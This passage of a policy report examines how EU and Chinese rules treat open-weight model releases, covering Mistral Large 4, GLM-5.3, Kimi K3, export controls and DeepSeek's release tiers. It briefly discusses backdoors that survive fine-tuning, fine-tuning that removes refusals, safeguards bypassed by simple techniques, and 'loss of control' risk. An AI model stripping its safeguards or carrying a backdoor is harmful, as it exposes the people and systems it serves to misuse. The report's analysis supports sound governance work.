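| Staged access, such as withholding the weights at first | Ends when the weights come out |
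| Giving others tools to reduce the risk | Helps hosts and businesses, but attackers can leave the tools out |
| Techniques that give quantitative safety guarantees | Could still work, but no such technique exists for large language models |

Mistral has released a tool of the kind in the fifth row. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) describes it as an open-weight classifier. A business writes its policy as a question, and the classifier answers yes or no for each text or image. A company that runs an open model for its staff could use the classifier to block dangerous requests.

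Whether a developer can comply therefore depends on the type of misuse. Thoroughly filtering the training data has shown promise against biological misuse in small models, but no comparable safeguard is known for hacking. The word "sufficiently" still gives developers some leeway, because a model too weak to do serious harm needs no robust safeguards. If a model could do serious harm without them, however, a developer that releases its weights can do very little to prevent its use for hacking.

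### Security, and the exemption for weaker models

Signatories must protect unreleased weights from theft, including by outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with up to €1 million and several months. This duty ends when the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights, so an open developer can comply fully. Until then, protection matters as much as it does for a closed model, because a theft during testing would release the weights before anyone had decided that releasing them was safe.

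A model is exempt from the security duty if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public, because a thief could download the better model instead. The rescinded US export rule had a similar exemption for the same reason.

The exemption makes sense only if the public model is better at whatever the attacker wants to do. It refers to capabilities in general and does not specify how to compare a model that is worse at programming than the public one but better at virology. The public model also does not have to come from a signatory or have passed any assessment. If the exemption is applied strictly, a developer should have to show that its model is inferior in every dangerous field before leaving the weights less protected. The exemption covers only theft, so a developer who qualifies for it must still test the model and reduce the risk of misuse.

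### The easier path for similar models

A developer can also avoid some duties by showing that its model is about as safe as an earlier one, which Samwald and colleagues call a "safe reference model". The comparison works as follows:

1. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter's publication, or have gone through the full assessment and come out as acceptable. There must also be no other good reason to think it unsafe.
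2. The developer must know enough about the reference model. It can assume this for its own models, and for any other model if it has everything a full assessment would require, including the weights.
3. The new model must bring no materially different way of causing the harm, and must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
4. No known difference between the two, for instance in their safeguards, may be likely to increase the risk materially.

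A model that passes does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If it passes for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates of its report to the AI Office and the public summary. The developer must still assess the model and judge the risk acceptable.

An open-weight model can serve as a reference, but its weights alone will rarely be enough, because a full assessment also needs information about training and safeguards. The harder case is when a developer hosts a model, judges it safe and then wants to publish the same weights. The benchmark scores would be identical, but the hosted version may have been safe only because of its filters and account bans. Under the fourth condition, the hosted version should not count as a reference for the downloadable one unless the developer had judged it safe without those controls.

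Small increases in capability can add up here too. Developers may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and a model that passes could apparently become the reference for the next one. The fixed tiers should stop the accumulated increase from growing indefinitely, provided the developer does not move them. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, developers who relied on it have six months to find another or complete the tests they skipped. For an open-weight model, those tests would come long after they could have influenced the release.

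### Monitoring and incident reports

A developer who no longer hosts a model can still do much of the monitoring set out in the Code. It can offer rewards for reports of flaws, keep a channel for complaints, and search software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse. Signatories must also give independent researchers free access to the model's most capable version. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to do this, so an open developer can meet this requirement more easily than a closed one. But an open developer cannot see the requests and answers on private copies, and these are the best evidence of what attackers are trying to do.

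Incident reports have strict deadlines, which start when the developer learns that its model was involved, or might well have been:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

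If a criminal used a private copy of an open-weight model to shut down a power station, the model's developer might never find out. The reporting period would then not begin, and the developer would not have broken the Code as long as it had kept looking for such incidents. If it did find out, it could report the date, the damage and the model's name. The final report should also explain the cause, including what the attacker typed and how the safeguards failed, but the developer could explain this only if investigators recovered the attacker's files.

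The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, which means the developer has taken corrective measures, including measures to reduce the risk. A developer might resolve an incident on a hosted model by blocking the technique, but it can't do this on private copies of an open model, so it isn't clear when the AI Office would consider an incident involving those copies resolved.

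### Do the duties amount to a ban?

No provision forbids publishing the weights of a systemic-risk model. Above some level of capability, however, the duties arguably amount to a ban, because a signatory of the Code may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. Its tests must account for attackers who fine-tune the model, so the risk depends on what the model can do once its protections are removed. If the unprotected model exceeds the developer's limit for hacking ability, none of the safeguards in the Code can reliably bring an open release back below that limit. A competitor could still offer an identical model by hosting it behind filters and vetting its users.

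The case against rests partly on the wording of the rules. Samwald and colleagues clearly expected some signatories to publish weights, because they wrote rules for the period before publication and suggested withholding weights "initially". They set no capability limit themselves. A developer can also make a release acceptable without changing the model, for example by giving defenders time to patch their software first.

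The Code sets no baseline for judging whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for attackers, which leaves room for a more troubling argument against a ban. A European developer could argue that its model lowers no barrier to hacking if GLM-5.3, which is just as capable, is already free to download. Developers are supposed to base their own tiers on capabilities, which should limit this argument, but signatories may add other measures of risk and must consider what else is on the market.

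The duties are best understood as a conditional ban. If a signatory sets its limit honestly and its unprotected model exceeds that limit, it may not publish the model until better safeguards or defences exist. But the developer chooses the limit and has a commercial reason to set it high. The effect on open release therefore depends largely on whether the AI Office is willing to challenge a limit that seems too high before the developer publishes the weights.

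### What the AI Office has done

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has had the power to demand documents, test models itself and fine developers. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Open weights make testing easier, because officials can download the model and fine-tune it without the developer's help, but they also make withdrawal much less effective.

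In the first four months, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, a withdrawal or a formal evaluation involving an open-weight model. That is weak evidence of inactivity, because the Act protects developers' confidential information, officials may prefer to settle problems privately, and four months is a short time to build a case. But GLM-5.3's weights were released during that period, in late August, and the Commission has not said publicly whether it considers GLM-5.3 a systemic-risk model.

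### Europe's open-model policy and Mistral Large 4

The Commission has its own reasons to want capable open models on the European market. Its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 encourages public bodies to buy European AI, especially open-source products. In January 2026 the Commission began consulting on a wider open-source strategy, which it presented as a way to reduce dependence on non-EU technology.

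Mistral is the European company best placed to benefit. It announced its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026 and released the weights at the end of the month, pitching the model to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). Large 4 has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Mistral trained it in its own European data centres.

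Security work is central to how Mistral promotes Large 4. The company argues that the filters on closed models block legitimate investigations, and that losing access to a model during an incident is itself a security risk. It reports that the preview version of Large 4 solved 93% of the tasks on Cybench and scored 82% on a test of reproducing real flaws in open-source software and then patching them. Leading closed models scored near zero on the second test because they refused the tasks. An attacker could also use a model that accepts such tasks to reproduce a flaw without patching it.

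Mistral followed part of the procedure in the Code by combining staged access with outside testing. It held the weights back for about three weeks while security companies, selected partners and state authorities tested a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". The delay was longer than Z.ai's two weeks for GLM-5.3. It lasted about 17 business days, slightly less than the 20 that Samwald and colleagues suggest, although some testing may have started before the announcement.

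Mistral also kept training the model during those weeks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the extra training raised the model's scores in programming and cyber defence. Its score on one command-line test rose from 28% to 41%. Some outside testers may therefore have examined a weaker model than the one Mistral published. For a systemic-risk model, the Code requires the developer to finish a new assessment before releasing a deliberate change of this kind.

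Mistral's evidence on safeguards is limited. In its release post, the company reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 87% for GLM-5.3. But Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both carried out simulated attacks in the tests described earlier, so a high refusal rate offers little reassurance. The rate also doesn't measure how the model behaves after someone fine-tunes it, which is the information the Code calls for.

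It is not clear whether Mistral treats Large 4 as a model with systemic risk. In its legal documentation, Mistral classified the previous model, Large 3, as a "General Purpose AI Model" with no mention of systemic risk, but that does not settle the status of Large 4. The training compute can be estimated from the hardware:

training operations ≈ chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

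Mistral says it used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and training took roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. If the chips averaged a third of that speed, the total is:

3,800 × 5.2 million × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.33 ≈ 1.6 × 10^25

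This is above the 10^25 threshold, and the total would fall below it only if the chips averaged less than about a fifth of their peak speed. Large 4 is therefore probably presumed to have systemic risk. Mistral could contest that by arguing that the model is well behind the most advanced ones, though its own claims about Large 4's cybersecurity abilities would weaken that argument.

Franzen reported before the release that Mistral planned to use a custom licence for Large 4. If the licence fails the Act's test for open source, Mistral has all the basic duties of a closed developer, whether or not the model is classified as having systemic risk. Only that classification would oblige Mistral to show that Large 4 is safe enough to publish even if someone removes its refusals.

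## How does China promote open-source models while naming their risks?

China's leaders have encouraged open source in AI since 2017 and have never published a rule on which weights are too dangerous to release. Officials have described the dangers mainly in nonbinding guidance. The binding rules on generative AI apply to services, so they mostly don't cover developers who only publish model weights.

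### From a 2017 slogan to a 2026 speech

The official phrase is "open source and openness" (开源开放). It entered AI policy in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, made it one of the four basic principles of its New Generation AI Development Plan. The drafters meant sharing research and technology in general. They cannot have been thinking of open-weight language models, because, as Webster points out, Google researchers had only just published the paper that led to such models. State media still use the phrase broadly. The newsletter AI Under Heaven notes that in March the state news agency Xinhua applied it to the design of AI chips.

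The State Council was more specific in its August 2025 "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through the economy. The plan called for supporting open-source communities, sharing more models, tools and datasets, and developing open-source projects with international influence. It also encouraged universities to give students credit for open-source work. Another aim was "helping Global South countries strengthen their AI capabilities" (quoted in Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*).

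President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. In the first of four points in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second, he said AI must be "secure and controllable" and called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent malicious use. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", presumably with American chip controls in mind. The official English text uses the term "open source" once. Xi did not mention weights or say which aim should give way if openness and control conflict.

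### Why open weights suit Beijing

Analysts' explanations usually start with China's shortage of computing power. According to Cheung and Wang, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result. The four biggest American technology companies spent $350 billion or more on AI in 2025, while their Chinese rivals spent under $40 billion combined.

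A developer with too few chips can't serve many customers, but other companies can run a published model on their own chips. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let others take on some of that demand. Outsiders may also improve a published model and share what they learn, but publishing doesn't give Moonshot the chips it needs to train the next one.

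Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. Most AI developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes it hard to switch to another company's chips. When a popular model is public, Huawei and its rivals can tune their products to run it well. Liang said domestic products were "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's advantage, but also that production was limited and that matching one Nvidia chip took four of Huawei's. Helping chipmakers is a weaker reason to publish weights than to share them, because a developer could give Huawei its weights privately. Publication mainly helps smaller chipmakers that would struggle to negotiate access.

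The third motive is influence abroad. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, and Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and that Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen. The Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin expects countries that adopt such models to accept Chinese technical standards too, an approach Zhang calls "using technology to carry rules".

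Open weights may not be a good way for China to gain influence. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, sees an opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. But a country that has downloaded a model can keep running it after a quarrel with Beijing, and can retrain it to remove answers it dislikes. Open weights therefore make Chinese AI attractive to governments that fear being cut off, although they might still come to depend on Chinese updates, cloud services or chips, which Beijing could withhold.

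China's own institutions also fear that a foreign closed model would send their data abroad and that its owner could withdraw it, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026. Zhang and a co-author argue that a Chinese closed model would keep the data at home but still leave users dependent on its owner. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run an open-weight model offline and fine-tune it on classified data. A powerful ministry could probably demand a private copy of a closed model, so publishing the weights matters more to smaller bodies.

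Cheung and Wang conclude that open weights fit Beijing's idea of national security, which includes development and technological independence. Promoting open models while warning of their risks is therefore less contradictory than it looks from outside, although released models remain just as easy to misuse.

### What the 2025 framework says about released weights

The AI Safety Governance Framework contains the fullest official treatment of that problem. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has issued the framework every September since 2024. It released version 2.0 in 2025 with CNCERT, the national computer emergency centre. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, guided the work, and contributors included Alibaba and Huawei. According to China Daily (2025), the preface lists the release of efficient, lightweight open-source models as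 one reason for the update, because it had made AI much easier to deploy.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The drafters worry that flaws will spread from one model to many. If a popular base model contains a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a particular input triggers, the backdoor may survive when companies fine-tune the model and when others build products on the fine-tuned versions. Alibaba's Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. If Qwen had a backdoor, Alibaba could publish a corrected model, but the maker of each derivative would have to start again from it.

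The drafters also warn that open-source foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". A criminal can take a capable model that someone else paid to train, even one with no flaws, and fine-tune it for fraud or hacking. OpenAI's researchers did something similar with gpt-oss to find out how harmful it could be made.

The technical countermeasure for open-source models is to assess more thoroughly how security flaws spread from them. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and for misuse they are right. Assessment may catch a backdoor, but it won't catch a malicious model, which works as its maker intended and which nobody will submit for assessment.

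The drafters fear "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Developers train models on large amounts of text, some of which is useful for making weapons. Systems with retrieval-augmented generation can also look up documents for the model to use in its answer. The drafters warn that extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire weapons knowledge in this way. One of their countermeasures is to exclude sensitive data on these weapons from training.

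Filtering sensitive material out of training data is a sensible choice for open weights, because thorough filtering is one of the few safeguards that can survive release, at least in biology. But it doesn't address retrieval, the route to misuse that the drafters describe, since a filtered model can still use documents that someone gives it. A general instruction to exclude sensitive data also leaves each developer to decide how much to remove, and weak filtering may achieve nothing.

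### Which countermeasures reach a developer who only publishes weights?

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that Version 2.0 has more than 30 safety recommendations, sorted by stage from development to use. The 2024 version sorted its recommendations by the type of organisation they addressed. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the change as a way to avoid gaps. Sorting by stage works well when one company builds and runs a product. With open weights, the developer carries out only the first stage and others carry out the rest, so it is less clear who is responsible. The middle column of the table shows who is in a position to act.

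| Countermeasure | Who can act | If a developer only publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Leave weapons data out of training | Developer | Applies, and the effect comes with the file |
| Assess how flaws spread from open-source models | Developer, and companies that build on the model | The developer can test the original, but not every later version |
| Be able to return to an earlier version | Developer | Changes nothing on other people's copies |
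| Check third-party tools for vulnerabilities | Whoever deploys the model | Does not apply |
| Keep logs and watermark the output | Whoever runs the service | Does not apply |
| Install emergency stops, including "one-click control" | Whoever runs the system | Does not reach private copies |
| Avoid entering sensitive data | Users | Does not apply |
| Grade the risk and adapt safeguards to it | Regulators of each industry, and companies | Hard to do before anyone knows how people will use the model |

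Only the first two require much of a developer who publishes weights and does nothing else. The developer would do both before release, and neither specifies a result that would make the release unacceptable.

The grading system might have provided such a limit. It grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and on what scale. On the day of release, a developer can measure only the system's intelligence. The same copy of GLM-5.3 could schedule hospital appointments or break into the hospital's network, and nobody can count the private copies. Grading by use therefore suits finished products much better than open weights, which people can build into almost any product.

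### The versions before and after

Version 2.0 mostly added detail on CBRN misuse, though Sheehan and Singer treat this material as one of its main advances. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already covered the danger that AI would give malicious actors knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also warned that AI could automate hacking, from finding flaws to writing phishing emails, and that flaws in a foundation model could pass to models built on it. Like version 2.0, it recommended keeping weapons data out of training. The 2025 version newly addressed open release, which it said helps flaws spread and gives criminals a better starting point.

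TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, according to the official notice on Xinhua's website (新华网), *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The new version gives hacking more prominence. Its preface says that AI has made cyberattacks far more automated, larger in scale and more capable, and is changing the balance between attack and defence. A new appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents. The framework also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), so development remains an aim despite the greater concern about attacks.

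Version 3.0 apparently also covers open-source models in more detail. In an interview for the state broadcaster CCTV, reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said it sets red lines for downloading and using them. These prohibitions apply to the person who receives the weights, so they could be useful inside China, where a company answers to a regulator, but a foreign criminal has no reason to respect them.

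Companies are also supposed to build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website (央广网), but they cannot withdraw weights once they are published. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that China still lacked regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. A year earlier, TC260 had made better assessment its main response to the risks of open-source models.

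### Guidance, standards and law

All three versions are guidance, but companies can't safely ignore them. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar who took part in the CCTV interview, compared version 3.0 to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Within four months of version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards it would need, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by the following autumn.

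The follow-up to version 2.0 has been less relevant to released weights. Ten days after publishing it, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risk, but the working title refers to AI applications, and a model on its own is not an application. TC260 also issued guidelines in September 2025 on responding to AI security incidents. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a revision of cybersecurity legislation created no new binding obligations for AI developers. Official concern about weapons is also uneven. AI Safety in China notes that China's white paper on arms control discussed AI and dual-use chemicals but no other CBRN or cyber misuse of AI.

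The most important binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images or other content to the public in mainland China, and a company that gives other businesses access to its model through an API also counts as a provider. They expressly exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public. The rules do not mention publishing weights.

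The duties make sense only for someone who runs a model. A provider must stop illegal output, retrain the model to prevent it, act against users who break the law, and report to the authorities. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and must register its algorithm. Someone who only uploads a file produces no output and has no accounts to suspend. Regulators had reason to focus on services. Their main concern, as Sheehan and Singer explain, has been politically sensitive content, and most people would encounter that through an app or website.

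If Z.ai only uploaded the weights of GLM-5.3, the Interim Measures would probably not apply to it. Any company that offers the model to the Chinese public as a chatbot is a provider, whether it is Z.ai or a Shanghai start-up that downloaded the weights. A bank that runs the model only for its staff is exempt. A criminal with a private copy breaks other laws but does not have a provider's duties.

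The rules indirectly affect some published weights because Chinese developers often host the models they publish. If a developer trains a model to pass the assessment for its hosted service and then releases the same weights, the released model keeps that training. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built in. There is much less sign of similar care about pathogens. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all of SecureBio's dangerous biology questions.

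Chinese authorities can also act against the websites that distribute models. The CAC runs recurring enforcement campaigns called Qinglang ("clear and bright"), which began with online content and now extend to open-source communities. According to China Policy's *Institutionalising open source*, a host can face penalties if it fails to verify users' identities or to remove problematic models promptly. Officials can therefore get a model removed from a Chinese site, but not from Hugging Face.

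Courts may make commercial users more careful. Just Security describes an infringement case in which a Chinese court distinguished between supplying an open-source model and using one commercially. The court held that the defendant had a duty of care over the content the model generated because it had profited from that content. By this reasoning, a developer who only supplies a model probably faces less legal risk than a company that modifies it and sells the results.

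### Has Beijing settled for openness?

Many people took Xi's speech as an endorsement of open-source AI. Quartz (2026) reported that he had presented China as its leading advocate. Releases since then fit that reading. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights ten days after the speech, and Z.ai published those of GLM-5.3 a month later. Webster has no doubt that the government could have stopped such releases, so it must have judged that the models it had seen posed tolerable risks.

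Webster still thinks the tension is unresolved. Xi's pairing of openness with control follows an old formula, also found in a version in the Interim Measures, in which development and security depend on each other and the state insists on both. On this view, one line about open source does not commit China to publishing every future model, especially since the slogan predates the models and covers much more than them. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gave a similar account in May, saying that Chinese leaders had opened AI safety for discussion but "haven't made up their mind".

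The word "controllable" is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another DigiChina contributor, points out that in Chinese policy it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi closed with a call to "forestall loss of control," which was, as far as Arcesati knew, the first time he had mentioned this risk for AI specifically. It is unclear whether he was thinking of misuse by someone with a downloaded model, though the speech mentioned malicious use separately.

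Webster also suggests that a cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model might make officials change course, because it could hurt China's own systems and bring the kind of blame the country faced over Covid. A demonstration that a model could help someone design a pathogen might also do so, though officials could respond with better safeguards and still allow open release. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change their approach, because anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience has to get through identity checks and surveillance, with or without an AI model.

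Officials may also think they can wait. Chinese experts have told Webster that because American companies are ahead, they will probably run into new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a release. This is reasonable for dangers that appear in a model's early months and the Americans disclose. It is less reassuring when the lead is only about four months, and it doesn't help with a danger discovered after the Chinese weights are public.

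Webster's view that the tension is unresolved fits the documents better, because leaders who had settled the matter would have little reason to have TC260 add to its warnings each year. Even so, Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk in both words and practice, and the releases of 2026 suggest that it still does. Schaefer expects Beijing to stay committed to open source for now while requiring more tests before release and tightening the rules on what companies may publish. Chinese scholars have already proposed tiers of control for open models, and officials have talked with leading developers about limits on the most advanced ones.

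## Is China moving towards limits on the release of weights?

China is moving towards checks before release, but it has adopted no rule that would clearly stop a company from publishing a model's weights. Scholars have proposed bans for the most dangerous models. The government's draft is milder and would mostly give officials advance notice. The most specific conditions for open release come from a developer, DeepSeek.

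### Tiers and a negative list

In May 2026 the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on open-source AI. According to Cheung and Wang, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control:

- Developers of basic and general-purpose technology would file a record with the regulator.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
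- Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed, or developers could open it only within a strictly controlled scope.

Chen's tiers depend on how important a technology is to the state, not on how much harm someone could do with it. A model might belong in the top tier because it is valuable, while a small model that is unusually good at virology might need only a filing.

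Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, focuses on misuse and wants the government to keep a negative list of models that developers may not publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Taken literally, the vulnerability criterion would cover almost every model that is good at programming, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. A workable version would need a threshold, such as the ability to build a complete exploit, and a baseline for comparison.

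Not everyone in the industry sees a need for limits. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to threaten China's security and the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for rival states but weaker for criminals, who can rent computing power.

None of these proposals is law, but by late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to ordinary readers.

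### The July meetings

Officials were discussing limits with companies at about the same time. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from early July, describes a month of meetings led by the Ministry of Commerce. Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and the state planning agency attended. Participants discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and more open. The limits might apply only to future models, and Reuters's sources did not know whether they would ever take effect.

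The report relies on three unnamed people, and neither the ministries nor the companies commented. According to these sources, officials also discussed making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal proprietary AI technology, and restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. Both measures would protect technology that companies keep to themselves. Two of the sources said officials were also deeply worried that Washington might use Claude Mythos, a closed foreign model, against Chinese interests.

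The talks did not stop the next big releases, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, although Z.ai had been at the meetings.

### The draft export catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The announcement, 商务部 (2026), invited comments until 15 November.

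Two of the draft's AI entries directly concern hacking. One would prohibit the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and the other would restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. In answers reproduced in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, and that it would be dangerous in the hands of non-state actors. The explanation of the AI entries does not mention biological or chemical weapons, though the biomedicine entries cover some laboratory technology for working with pathogens.

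Other entries cover large models in general. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports that the draft would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive legal class of data, and restrict those trained on "important data". It would also restrict the core technology of any model that meets one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
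- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

The training threshold is the same as in the rescinded US export rule, and size is again a poor guide to danger. According to 荣, Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3 has well under half as many and probably also falls short of the training threshold, but it is better at writing exploits. Only the ranking condition could cover a new model like GLM-5.3, and published summaries do not specify which ranking counts.

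The draft also has criteria for agents, which are closer to what an attacker needs. One is the ability to break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks and complete at least 90% of them. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of finishing a 20-step chain is:

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

An agent that barely met this standard could still finish one in eight long jobs. Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step network attack in about one in eight attempts.

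What a company must do depends on how a restricted model reaches foreigners:

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through an API, app or website | Not a technology export |
| A lightweight version runs on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| The company installs it locally for a foreign customer | Needs a licence |
| The company installs it on its own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
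| The company releases it as open source | Can get an automatic licence |
| The technology is already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry describes automatic licensing as 即报即出, meaning that a company can export almost as soon as it declares the export.

This licensing arrangement is nearly the opposite of what would guard against misuse. A Chinese company needs an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one foreign bank, and officials can find out who the bank is, but the company gets a licence automatically if it releases the same weights publicly.

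### Is the first upload an export?

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 2.5 trillion parameters and wants to upload the weights to Hugging Face, an American platform. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部) excludes technology from the controls if it has *already* entered the public domain, for example through open-source release or an academic paper. The company could argue that this exclusion covers open-source technology, but the weights are private until the upload finishes, so the exclusion would not yet apply to them.

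The ministry's answers also suggest that an open release can count as an export. Its test for a technology export is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, as it does in an upload to a foreign platform. It also lists open-sourcing among the technology exports that qualify for automatic licences. The summary in 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise states that models that are already open fall outside the controls, while future open releases can get automatic licences.

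A little evidence comes from the registrations that companies already have to make for exports of the listed technologies while the ministries finish the catalogue. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary on the draft by the CCTV account 玉渊谭天, reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. The commentary does not specify whether the registrations covered the open releases, so the companies may have registered only the licensing deals. Still, the first upload of a restricted model is probably an export, and one that the ministry intends to allow.

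Several cases remain uncertain:

- **A Chinese platform first.** A company could publish the weights on a Chinese site that foreigners can also use, then copy them to Hugging Face. By then the technology would be public. The ministry has not explained whether the original publication would count as an export.
- **Unusual licences.** The ministry has not defined "open source" in its explanation. Officials would probably accept GLM-5.3's licence, which is not quite open source in the strict sense, but they would not have to.
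- **Prohibited technology.** A lawyer quoted in 玉渊谭天 explains that companies can apply to export restricted technology but cannot export prohibited technology at all. An automatic licence would presumably not help a model that officials placed under the malicious-code entry.

The last case matters most for misuse. A general-purpose model that can write working exploits could arguably count as technology for generating malicious code, which would let officials block its release, much as Huang proposes. They probably intend something narrower, such as a system built to produce malware, because the ministry promises that the great majority of AI technology will remain free to export. But they could still adopt the broader reading if a model alarmed them.

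Officials would learn from registration that a release was coming, but little about its danger. The form mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. An open release has no particular recipient or destination and usually no price. Safety test results are not among the main items listed by the Ministry of Commerce (商务部).

The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, three weeks after the consultation closed. Until they do, the registration rule stays in force and the licensing rules remain proposals.

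### Z.ai's two-week delay

Developers have begun to set conditions of their own. Z.ai, for example, waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. According to EconoTimes, Z.ai said the model's unexpected jump in hacking ability came during post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text.

This was a staged release of the kind NIST recommends. But published accounts don't mention any test result that would have made Z.ai wait longer or keep the weights private, so the delay looks more like a fixed preparation period than a time for deciding whether to publish. The delay also had little lasting benefit, since simple techniques still got past the model's safeguards in most of Anthropic's attempts.

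### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

DeepSeek went further on 3 December, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company still intends to publish weights. But it will now approve hosted services and open releases separately, so a model that is safe enough to host will not automatically qualify for download.

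DeepSeek assesses four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each, it compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models available through an API. It does not use an overall score, because a model that is mediocre on average could still be the most dangerous in one field.

| Tier | Ability in the field | Conditions for publishing the weights |
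|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analyse the risk against "red lines", add safeguards, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
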